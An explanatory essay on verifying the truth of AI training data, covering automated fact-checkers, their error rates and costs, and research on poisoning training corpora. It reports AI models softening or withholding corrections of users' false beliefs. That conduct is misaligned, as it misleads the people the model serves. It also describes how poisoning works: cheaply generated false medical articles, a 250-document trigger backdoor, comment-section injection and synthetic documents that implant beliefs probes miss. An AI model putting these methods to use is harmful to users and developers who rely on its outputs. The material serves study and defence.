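# Verifying the Truth of AI Training Data: Whether It Can Be Done at Scale and Whether Developers Should Try

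## What it would mean for training data to be true

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, called its corpus, most of which comes from the public web. The web holds encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, but also rumours, sales copy, honest mistakes and outdated figures. Models sometimes repeat such errors, so some researchers, companies and lawmakers want to find and deal with falsehoods in the corpus itself. Whether that makes sense depends on how a model uses its corpus and on what it means to call a piece of web text false.

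### From corpus to assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units that a model processes and predicts, each about three quarters of an English word. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula for the penalty on each token as −log P(token | all preceding tokens). Pretraining minimizes the total penalty over the corpus, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

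Suppose a fictional town called Otterby had 40,000 inhabitants in 2010 and has 52,000 today. A hundred pages in the corpus contain the words "the population of Otterby is", followed by the old number on seventy pages and the new one on thirty. A model that gives the old number a probability of 70 percent and the new one 30 percent receives an average penalty of 0.61 at that point (using natural logarithms and counting each number as one token). A model that gives the old number 10 percent and the new one 90 percent receives an average penalty of 1.64. Pretraining will therefore push the more accurate model back towards 70 to 30.

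In real corpora, however, the words before the gap differ from page to page, so a model can learn that census tables give 52,000 and old travel blogs 40,000, and predict each figure in its own context. Web text also mixes statements from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with statements from the conspiracy site InfoWars, and doesn't mark which are true. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models also learn to group writers who tend to be right, by shared features such as a formal style, and can then write like that group. On what they call the classic view, a model asked about vaccines would instead produce whichever statement is most frequent.

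A model can write like a reliable source and still state falsehoods. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, cites as an example of models imitating popular misconceptions. More pretraining does not reliably fix this. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a few claims that are obviously true or false (the Renaissance began in Japan), then asked about claims where the right answer is surprising (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there). They repeated the test on copies of the same model saved at successive points in pretraining. The model's ability to distinguish true claims from ones that only sound true dropped and recovered suddenly instead of improving steadily.

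Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but makes an unreliable assistant. Post-training trains it to answer questions. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward answers that pass some test, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how post-training at the AI company Anthropic reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. The objective in post-training therefore does include truth, or at least somebody's judgement of it.

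Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models together with all of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a shorter stage on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at about 45 billion tokens, so the pretraining corpus is about 130 times larger. Someone checking all of a model's training data would therefore spend nearly all of their effort on pretraining text.

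### Accuracy and honesty

Suppose the town of Otterby has grown from 40,000 inhabitants to 52,000, and two assistants both tell a user that it has 40,000. The first learned the old number, gives it whenever anyone asks, and uses it to calculate how many schools the town needs. The second answers 52,000 when asked neutrally and uses that number in its calculations, but it tells this user 40,000 because its operator has told it to make the town sound small and quaint. Both statements are equally false, but the first assistant is only inaccurate, while the second is dishonest because it knows the correct number.

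Accuracy is how often a model's statements are true, and honesty is whether they match what it internally represents as true. *Truthful AI* defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. But a system that has no beliefs and never states anything also meets all three definitions, so usefulness has to count as well.

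Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for anything in a language model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. By that standard, the paper found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A cleaner corpus might well fix the first Otterby assistant, but it is much less clear what it could do for the second, which already has the right number.

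### What a corpus contains

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats, using small classifiers trained to imitate a large model's judgements. Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent, product pages 11.5 percent, news articles 9.0 percent and comment sections 8.3 percent. Knowledge articles, which they define as neutral in style and published by a moderated site or a reputable source, made up 3.6 percent, and academic writing 2.7 percent. The text people picture when they imagine checking facts is therefore a small part of the whole.

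The format of a text is only a rough guide to whether it makes claims that can be true or false, so one has to look at individual sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) defines a factual claim as a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and that is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. People find it hard to identify which sentences contain such claims. When three annotators began marking them in a chatbot's answers, their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After practice and discussion, it rose to 0.72.

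Some checkable claims were true when written but are false now, and many web pages carry no date. Metropolitansky and Larson quote a sentence predicting that solar power may become the main source of American electricity in as little as "10 years from now", which nobody can check without knowing when it was written. Other claims are in dispute because experts disagree or there isn't enough evidence. Professional fact-checkers have long needed more than two verdicts for this reason. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (2019), which draws on the fact-checking site Snopes, includes the verdicts "mixture", "unproven", "outdated" and "legend".

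Opinions are not true or false in the way factual claims are, but they often contain facts. *AFaCTA* (2024) treats an opinion as a judgement drawn from facts, and also counts the sentence as a factual claim if it states those facts explicitly. "The council wasted two million on the bypass" is a complaint, but the amount spent can be checked. Fiction contains few checkable claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) ran a claim-extraction program on model-written stories and found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence. A novel in which London has a king called Arthur II is not misinformation, and a model trained without any fiction would be a poor writer.

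A text can also report a falsehood without asserting it, as when a historian quotes a propaganda leaflet or a doctor repeats a myth in order to refute it. Debunkings are among the most useful pages for a model to learn from, but they contain sentences that a search for falsehoods would flag. Finally, much web text, such as menus, search results, questions, and instructions, asserts nothing. Pages that serve mainly as lists of other content made up 7.9 percent of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

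Most pages mix several of these. Here is an invented blog post:

> Otterby is the prettiest town on the river. It has 40,000 people and one bridge, which opened in 1931. My grandmother used to tell us that the engineer walled up his dog in the east pier. He didn't; the dog outlived him. The council says the bypass has cut traffic in the centre by a third, though none of the shopkeepers believe it. Go in May, before the coaches start.

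Underneath, a reader has commented that the dog *is* in the pier and that his uncle saw the bones.

This document is hard to label true or false as a whole. The first sentence is a matter of taste and the last is advice. Suppose the bridge date is correct. The population was right in 2010 and is wrong today, so a checker needs to know when the author wrote the post. The story about the dog is false, and the author says so, but a program that extracts single sentences could attribute the grandmother's mistake to the author. The reader's comment, on the same page and perhaps in the same file, does assert that the story is true. The document correctly reports the council's statement about traffic, whether or not traffic fell.

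Splitting a page into separate claims eases some of these problems and worsens others. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which one speaker, John Smith, supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in health care and mark an accurate sentence as false.

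### Five things to do with a false claim

Suppose a checker nonetheless settles on one claim, that Otterby now has 40,000 inhabitants, and correctly judges it false. The developer still has to decide what to do with the seventy pages that contain it.

- Delete it. The developer removes the sentence, or more often the page. The model then sees only 52,000, but if whole pages go it may also lose the date of the bridge and the correction about the dog.
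- Correct it. A person or another model writes 52,000 in place of 40,000. The rest of the page survives, though a post from 2012 now contains a number that its author could not have known, and the corrector's own mistakes enter the corpus under someone else's name.
- Down-weight it. The text stays, but the model meets it less often. If the outdated pages come up half as often as before, the probability of the old number in the earlier calculation falls from 70 percent to about 54 percent.
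- Label it. The wording stays as it was and the developer attaches a note of its date, its source or its reliability, so that the model can learn what an old blog said without learning it as a fact about the town. The nonprofit LawZero has proposed a version of this.
- Leave it, and rely on later training. The model learns from the mixed corpus, and post-training teaches the assistant to give the true answer.

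Developers already routinely down-weight some training data, though for reasons other than truth. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would most improve scores on two standard tests. In the mix they found, science and technology rose from 4.1 to 25.5 percent of the training text. Ettinger and colleagues gave documents with higher quality scores a larger share of the Olmo 3 corpus.

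Some evidence supports relying on later training. Joshi and colleagues took Alpaca, an instruction-following model, and trained it further on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They then tested it on 164 other TruthfulQA questions that the facts in the training answers did not help it solve. The share of responses that an automatic grader judged truthful rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers lowered the share to about 10 percent. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

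The result is weaker than it looks, however. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct reply in TruthfulQA, so a model can do well by learning to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, human graders judged 59 percent of answers truthful, up from 54 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

Two separate questions remain. The first is whether anyone can verify a corpus of several trillion tokens, including its jokes and outdated census figures, at an acceptable cost and with few enough mistakes. The second is whether developers should try, which depends partly on whether models that learn from cleaner text become more accurate or more honest, and partly on who decides what counts as true. *Truthful AI* points out that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so any mechanism for deciding will make errors, and that an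 established arbiter could make those errors permanent or be taken over by people who want it for propaganda or censorship. Making a model honest does not prevent this, because a developer who can choose what the model believes can have it sincerely state falsehoods.

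## Checking every claim: automated fact-checkers and the size of a corpus

The most direct way to verify a corpus would be to check every claim in it, and programs already do this for short texts. The best known is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built it to grade chatbot answers and described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A pretraining corpus is tens of billions of times longer than one answer, so error rates and prices that are negligible for one answer become significant for the corpus.

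### How SAFE checks a text

SAFE first has a language model split each sentence into separate facts. The sentence "It has 40,000 people and one bridge, which opened in 1931", from the invented post about Otterby, contains three facts: the population, the number of bridges and the opening date. The model then rewrites each fact to stand alone, so that "it opened in 1931" becomes "the bridge in Otterby opened in 1931". According to *VeriFact* (2025), an earlier checker called FActScore didn't have this rewriting step.

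SAFE also drops facts it classes as irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites the criticism that this throws away many checkable claims. Next the model writes a Google query, reads the results and refines the query. When Metropolitansky and Larson used this method, they ran five queries per claim and kept the top three results from each. Finally the model decides whether the results support the fact. They would not support the figure for Otterby's population, because current pages give 52,000.

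VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that the DeepMind team compared SAFE with crowdworkers on roughly 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72 percent. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the team found SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost about one-twentieth as much as the human raters. The researcher Gary Marcus objected to the word "superhuman", arguing that beating an underpaid crowdworker is not the same as beating a professional fact-checker.

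SAFE and the raters disagreed on 28 percent of the facts. If the 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was wrong on 24 percent of these, so it got at least about 7 percent of all facts wrong, not counting any that the raters also got wrong.

### The checkers of 2025 and 2026

Later systems search less and make fewer mistakes. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and judges claims in a single model call. For *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse the results for the whole group. They compared it with older checkers on human-annotated chatbot answers. The last column below is macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims, with 100 as a perfect score.

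| Checker | Web searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Some of those claims may be true but lack evidence, so the share of falsehoods a checker would miss could be somewhat different.

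Checkers do much better when they are given the right source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on falsified claims, along with the documents those claims cited. The models rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest falsifications, such as wrong attributions, and nearly all plain negations. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

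Finding the source is harder. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims from three datasets. When it searched only the annotators' own evidence, it judged 65 to 81 percent of the claims correctly, depending on the dataset. When it had to search 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting it search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Some errors were unrelated to searching. In one case, the model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but gave the verdict "supported". Larger models would presumably do better, but a developer with billions of claims to check has a strong reason to use a small one.

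### Three hundred billion claims

Suppose a developer runs such a checker over a whole corpus. Every input here is an assumption.

- The corpus has 15 trillion tokens, the size that *AICC* (2025) gives for FineWeb, a public web corpus.
- It contains one checkable claim per 50 tokens, or 300 billion claims. Encyclopedia text is much denser. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, got 89,300 facts from 10,000 short passages, roughly one for every three to nine tokens. Menus, fiction and product pages would bring the average down.
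- Two percent of the claims are false. Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, though the contradicted fact may be the correct one. The rest of the web could be much worse.
- The checker is right 95 percent of the time, on true and false claims alike. The results above suggest that this is generous.

The corpus then holds 6 billion false claims and 294 billion true ones. The checker flags 5.7 billion of the false claims, but it also flags 5 percent of the true ones, which is 14.7 billion claims. Only 28 percent of its flags are therefore correct. If the developer deletes every flagged claim, 279.6 billion claims remain, of which 0.3 billion are false. The deletion reduces the false share from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, but it also removes 5 percent of the true claims.

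The result depends heavily on the inputs. The last row uses EAVer's rate of wrongly accepted claims and still assumes that the checker flags 5 percent of true claims.

| Claims that are false | Checker | Flags that are correct | False share after deletion | Truths lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% accurate | 28% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2% | 99% accurate | 67% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 10% | 95% accurate | 68% | 0.6% | 5% |
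| 0.5% | 95% accurate | 9% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 2% | misses 36% of falsehoods | 21% | 0.8% | 5% |

Semnani and colleagues ran into the same problem on a small scale. Their program, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict a given fact. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those flags (52 percent).

Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and Google charges $14, so one search per claim would cost between $3 billion and $4.2 billion. If the model reads 2,000 tokens of results per claim and writes 100, that adds about $200 million at Google's lowest current rates of $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written. Five searches per claim, as in SAFE's method, would raise the search cost to at least $15 billion. Sharing searches between claims at the rate in EAVer's training examples,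 about one search for every six verdicts, would lower it to roughly $500 million. A developer with its own search index would not pay list prices.

People cannot feasibly check every claim themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts took about six minutes to check each fact, while a model judge took two seconds and cost about a third of a cent. At six minutes each, checking 300 billion claims would take 15 million people a year of work.

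A developer could instead check only the most popular 1 percent of the corpus. That would still be 3 billion claims and would cost about $32 million at the lower search price. But popular pages may be more accurate than the rest, and if only 0.5 percent of their claims are false, 91 percent of the flags will be wrong.

Checking a single field looks more promising, because a trusted reference, such as a medical database, can replace the open web. If the reference raises accuracy to 99 percent, two thirds of the flags are correct. If the field makes up 1 percent of the corpus, checking it at a third of a cent per claim costs about $10 million.

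### Which truths a checker loses

The 5 percent of truths that the checker deletes would include a disproportionate share of claims that few pages discuss, because a checker that relies on searching will do worst on those. Metropolitansky and Larson counted a claim as unsupported if the search returned nothing. That rule is reasonable for grading a chatbot, but used to filter a corpus it would delete a correct fact that only one local historian had written down. The checker in *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) can label such a claim "unverifiable" instead. One version gave that label on its first attempt to 49 of 150 statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated.

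Checkers have a similar problem with new facts. On the day Otterby publishes its census, one page gives 52,000 and all the older ones give 40,000. The checker has to work out that the single page is newer, not wrong. CLAIRE's false alarms included facts from different periods that it treated as contradictory, as well as historical and scientific questions on which scholars had changed their minds. A checker may also wrongly flag surprising findings, because most existing text supports a different conclusion.

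A checker's average error rate can hide a much higher error rate on truths that are new, surprising or obscure. Suppose these make up 10 percent of the truths in a corpus, and the checker wrongly flags 30 percent of them but only about 2 percent of the others. It wrongly flags about 5 percent of truths overall, but removing everything it flags would delete nearly a third of the facts that a model could least easily learn elsewhere.

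### Errors that the checker and the corpus share

Running a second checker seems an obvious remedy. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts 5 percent of false claims, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.25 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for mistakes that are not independent. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, both checkers accept a false claim with probability

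p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The measured correlation between different models' answers averaged about 0.25. At that level, the two checkers would both accept 1.4 percent of false claims, nearly six times as many as if their errors were independent.

Choosing models from different developers helps little. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a falsehood. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Better models don't solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more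 of their errors.

These studies compare models with each other, and none of them measures whether a checker shares the errors of the corpus it checks. There is good reason to expect that it does, because the checker learned from much the same web text as the corpus contains, and its searches return many of the same pages. If seventy pages give the wrong population for Otterby, the checker may have learned the wrong number from them and may then find those pages again as evidence for it. The falsehoods that survive would then tend to be the widely repeated ones, which a new model is most likely to learn. This risk is especially high in a plan such as xAI's, in which a company's own model corrects the corpus for its successor.

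Reference works contain errors too. Semnani and colleagues describe a claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a dukedom in 1515. One Wikipedia article supports that date, while a table in another puts it 23 years earlier. A checker that stops at the first relevant page will accept whichever date that page gives.

### The case for checking anyway

Supporters of automated checking can reply that the technology is improving quickly. On the test above, EAVer accepted about half as many unsupported claims as SAFE and used about a thirtieth as many searches. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks comments in scientific peer reviews, matched the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. If a checker reached 99.8 percent accuracy, nine in ten of the claims it flagged would be false, even if only 2 percent of all claims were false.

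The loss of truths may also matter less than it appears, since a well-known fact occurs on thousands of pages and survives the deletion of a few. Developers already lose a lot of good text for other reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, found that among useful factual pages ranked in a search engine's top five, the developers' own selection process had discarded 24 percent, and another 41 percent had never entered the raw corpus. Compared with those losses, losing 5 percent of truths to reduce falsehoods twentyfold could be worthwhile, provided that the lost truths mostly appear elsewhere.

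A developer could down-weight a flagged page instead of deleting it, which would make a wrong flag less harmful, or send it to a person to check. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. People could not review all 20.4 billion flags from the calculation, since that would take a million of them a year at six minutes per flag, but they could review the claims that recur on the most pages, where errors do the most damage.

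The amount of text to check will keep growing. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write misleading news articles and an AI agent check them. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing them.

### Recognising an error and correcting the user

Checking a corpus is supposed to help a model give its users correct information, but a model can recognise a falsehood and still leave the user believing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested seven models on 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor repeated it while asking for search terms or academic papers. Most of the models objected less often to the second kind of prompt, and less when the user attributed the error to a textbook than to a friend.

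The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of responses to requests for search terms and papers, often indirectly. When they pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they usually did so only through hints and qualifications. In 29.4 percent of all responses, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first.

The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading a response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even after reading one, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time, and German speakers 43.8 percent. After indirect pushback, both figures were below 29 percent. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that agreed first and then objected indirectly changed ratings significantly.

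When the researchers made each response begin with "Wait a minute", without changing the training data, the models objected to false statements more often. In English, some objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. Some models also began objecting to correct statements.

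## Planted medical falsehoods and the database used to detect them

Checking one field against a trusted reference looked more promising than checking the whole web, and medicine is an obvious field to start with. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in a corpus and measured the effect on models trained on it. They then built a program that detects medical errors by checking claims against a database.

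### The simulated attack

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text where developers will use it for training. Researchers simulated it on a copy of The Pile, a popular public corpus. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 percent of the documents in The Pile mention these topics. Most mentions are in papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, but a significant share are on open web pages, which nobody reviews.

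A language model wrote 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. Alber and colleagues trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one of them on clean text. In the training data for each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the tokens. In later experiments, the team targeted vaccines alone, lowered the share of false text step by step, and trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens.

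To measure harm, the team had each model continue short openings, such as the name of a drug followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinicians read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether they contained harmful medical errors.

The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages about both the targeted topics and medical topics that the false articles did not cover. The smallest share of false text with a statistically significant effect was 0.001 percent, or about a million tokens in some 1,700 articles, in a 4-billion-parameter model. At that level, TechSpot reports, more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful passages. This figure is presumably in percentage points, because a relative increase that small would not be detectable in a few hundred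 passages.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning. Models this small probably score little better than guessing on medical exams, which leaves them little room to do worse. But Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, got a similar result with a larger model. They taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capital cities, such as Berlin for France. On a broad test of 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.3 points lower than a copy trained the same way on the true capitals.

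Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models. They told one to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful passages. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the team notes that ordinary assistants, which have been, might respond better.

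### Looking up medical claims in a database

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triplets, each made up of two concepts and the relationship between them. Alber and colleagues used a graph called BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed. After they removed synonyms, it held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets. To see how the check works, suppose a model writes that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, in which a blood vessel in the brain bleeds.

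1. GPT-4 picks out the medical statements and writes each one as a triplet, here "aspirin / treats / hemorrhagic stroke".
2. A much smaller model finds the closest entry in the graph for each part. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph has an exact match, the program discards the looser ones.
3. The program looks up the resulting triplet, "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". The graph does not contain it, so the statement counts as false.
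4. If the original statement was negative, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" therefore counts as true.
5. The program flags any passage that contains at least one false statement.

The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7 percent.

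These scores depend on how many of the test passages were harmful. According to the paper's supplement, the check classified 78.1 percent of the passages correctly. Together with recall and precision, this implies that about 71 percent of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56 percent of the harmless ones. When relationships were extracted by hand instead of by GPT-4, the same arithmetic implies that the check wrongly flagged 22 percent of the harmless passages.

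When the team tested the program on triplets taken directly from the graph, mixed with scrambled ones, its F1 score was 99.3 percent, so few of its errors come from looking up triplets. Most come from turning prose into triplets, matching them to the graph, and treating any fact missing from the graph as false.

### From answers to training text

This check screens a model's output but leaves the corpus unchanged, so the false articles continue to influence the model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, says the check runs in near-real time and is easy to deploy on consumer-grade hardware. It can also catch errors that a model makes up and that are absent from its training data. A false alarm does fairly little harm, because the system can withhold the answer or refer it to a doctor.

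False alarms matter much more in a corpus. Suppose a developer runs the check on a million medical passages, 1 percent of them harmful. The check would flag about 9,200 of the 10,000 harmful passages, but also about 558,000 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct, and deleting everything it flagged would remove more than half of the harmless passages. At the lower false-alarm rate of 22 percent, about 4 percent of flags would be correct. Ordinary medical pages may be easier or harder to check than the test passages, but the earlier assumption that a medical reference could make a checker 99 percent accurate looks very optimistic.

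If 4.5 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus needed checking, a cheap model could read that text for about $170,000 at the prices used earlier. The larger problem is that the program would need to distinguish claims that the graph contradicts from claims that it merely lacks. Otherwise it would delete reports of new treatments, which no existing graph contains. The team did list relationships that exclude each other, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", to help choose between possible matches. They left the list out of their main experiments because writing such rules by hand would be impractical for a graph with many relationships.

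A corpus checker would need to recognise when a page only quotes a myth. It would also need more detail than a simple triplet holds, because a drug can be safe at one dose and dangerous at another, or suitable for adults but not for infants.

Medicine suits the method better than most fields. Much of its knowledge consists of stable relationships between named things, it has standard vocabularies that link synonyms, and researchers have indexed its literature for decades. Even so, a suitable database was hard to find. The US National Institutes of Health maintains a well-known one that combines more than 200 medical vocabularies, but it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The database matched only about 11 percent of the harmless relationships in the team's test. Most other biomedical graphs cover genes and basic science. BIOS itself comes from PubMed,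 which includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

Chemistry and geography have reference tables for some of their facts, but politics, war reporting, economics and local history have no comparable database of settled relationships. Many disputes in those fields are about causes, motives or very recent events.

### How many documents it takes

Alber and colleagues measured poison as a share of the corpus. If the share determines whether an attack works, larger corpora are harder to poison, because 0.001 percent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens, or 250,000 articles of the length they used. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between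 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and taught them to write gibberish whenever a particular string, called a trigger, appeared in the prompt. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

But teaching a model to write gibberish after a trigger is different from teaching it a falsehood. The trigger is a rare string, so almost nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow it. A false claim about vaccines competes with every accurate page about vaccines. The number of documents needed to plant a falsehood may therefore grow with the number of accurate ones, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

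In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested planted opinions by adding text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The same share of poisoned tokens shifted preferences by roughly the same amount at every model size. Post-training then removed more of the shift from larger models. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of it, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent.

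The same study estimated how often planted text would get into a corpus. The researchers found comment sections, where outsiders can post text, on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from a large web archive. In their simulation, text planted in such a section survived collection and filtering about 4 percent of the time. A randomly chosen page therefore had about a 0.13 percent chance of carrying planted text into the corpus, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the public corpus they studied. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. In a simulation, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims, presumably because they read like ordinary statements.

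### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

A model might repeat a planted claim without relying on it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by planting 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all describing a world in which the fact was true. The researchers then trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

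One planted falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Its answers generally reflected the higher temperature. Most planted beliefs survived when the researchers told models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. Most also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, often could not distinguish the planted falsehoods from true facts.

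The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The method worked much better for plausible technical falsehoods and invented recent events. Consistency between the documents mattered more than how credible their sources looked. The experiments on contradictory training data extend this finding.

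The planted documents made up half of the training text in these experiments, a far larger share than an outsider could plant in a pretraining corpus. The results still cast doubt on the idea that honesty training will make up for a bad corpus, because a model can repeat a planted falsehood without being dishonest.

Other ways of planting claims have shallower effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, when challenged, models trained to accept facts supplied in a prompt gave them up more readily than models trained on documents about one particular fact. Tian and Rizoiu gave eight models 1,000 short statements of each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers used each model's yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards, choices of the false capital rose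 by only 2 to 14 percentage points. Bare repetition seems to change what a model says more than what it does, although the two studies used different models and tests.

A model can also repeat a planted story without its original details. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts, and it mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. It often left out the false number, so a checker that searched only for that number would miss the false story.

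### State propaganda in training and in search

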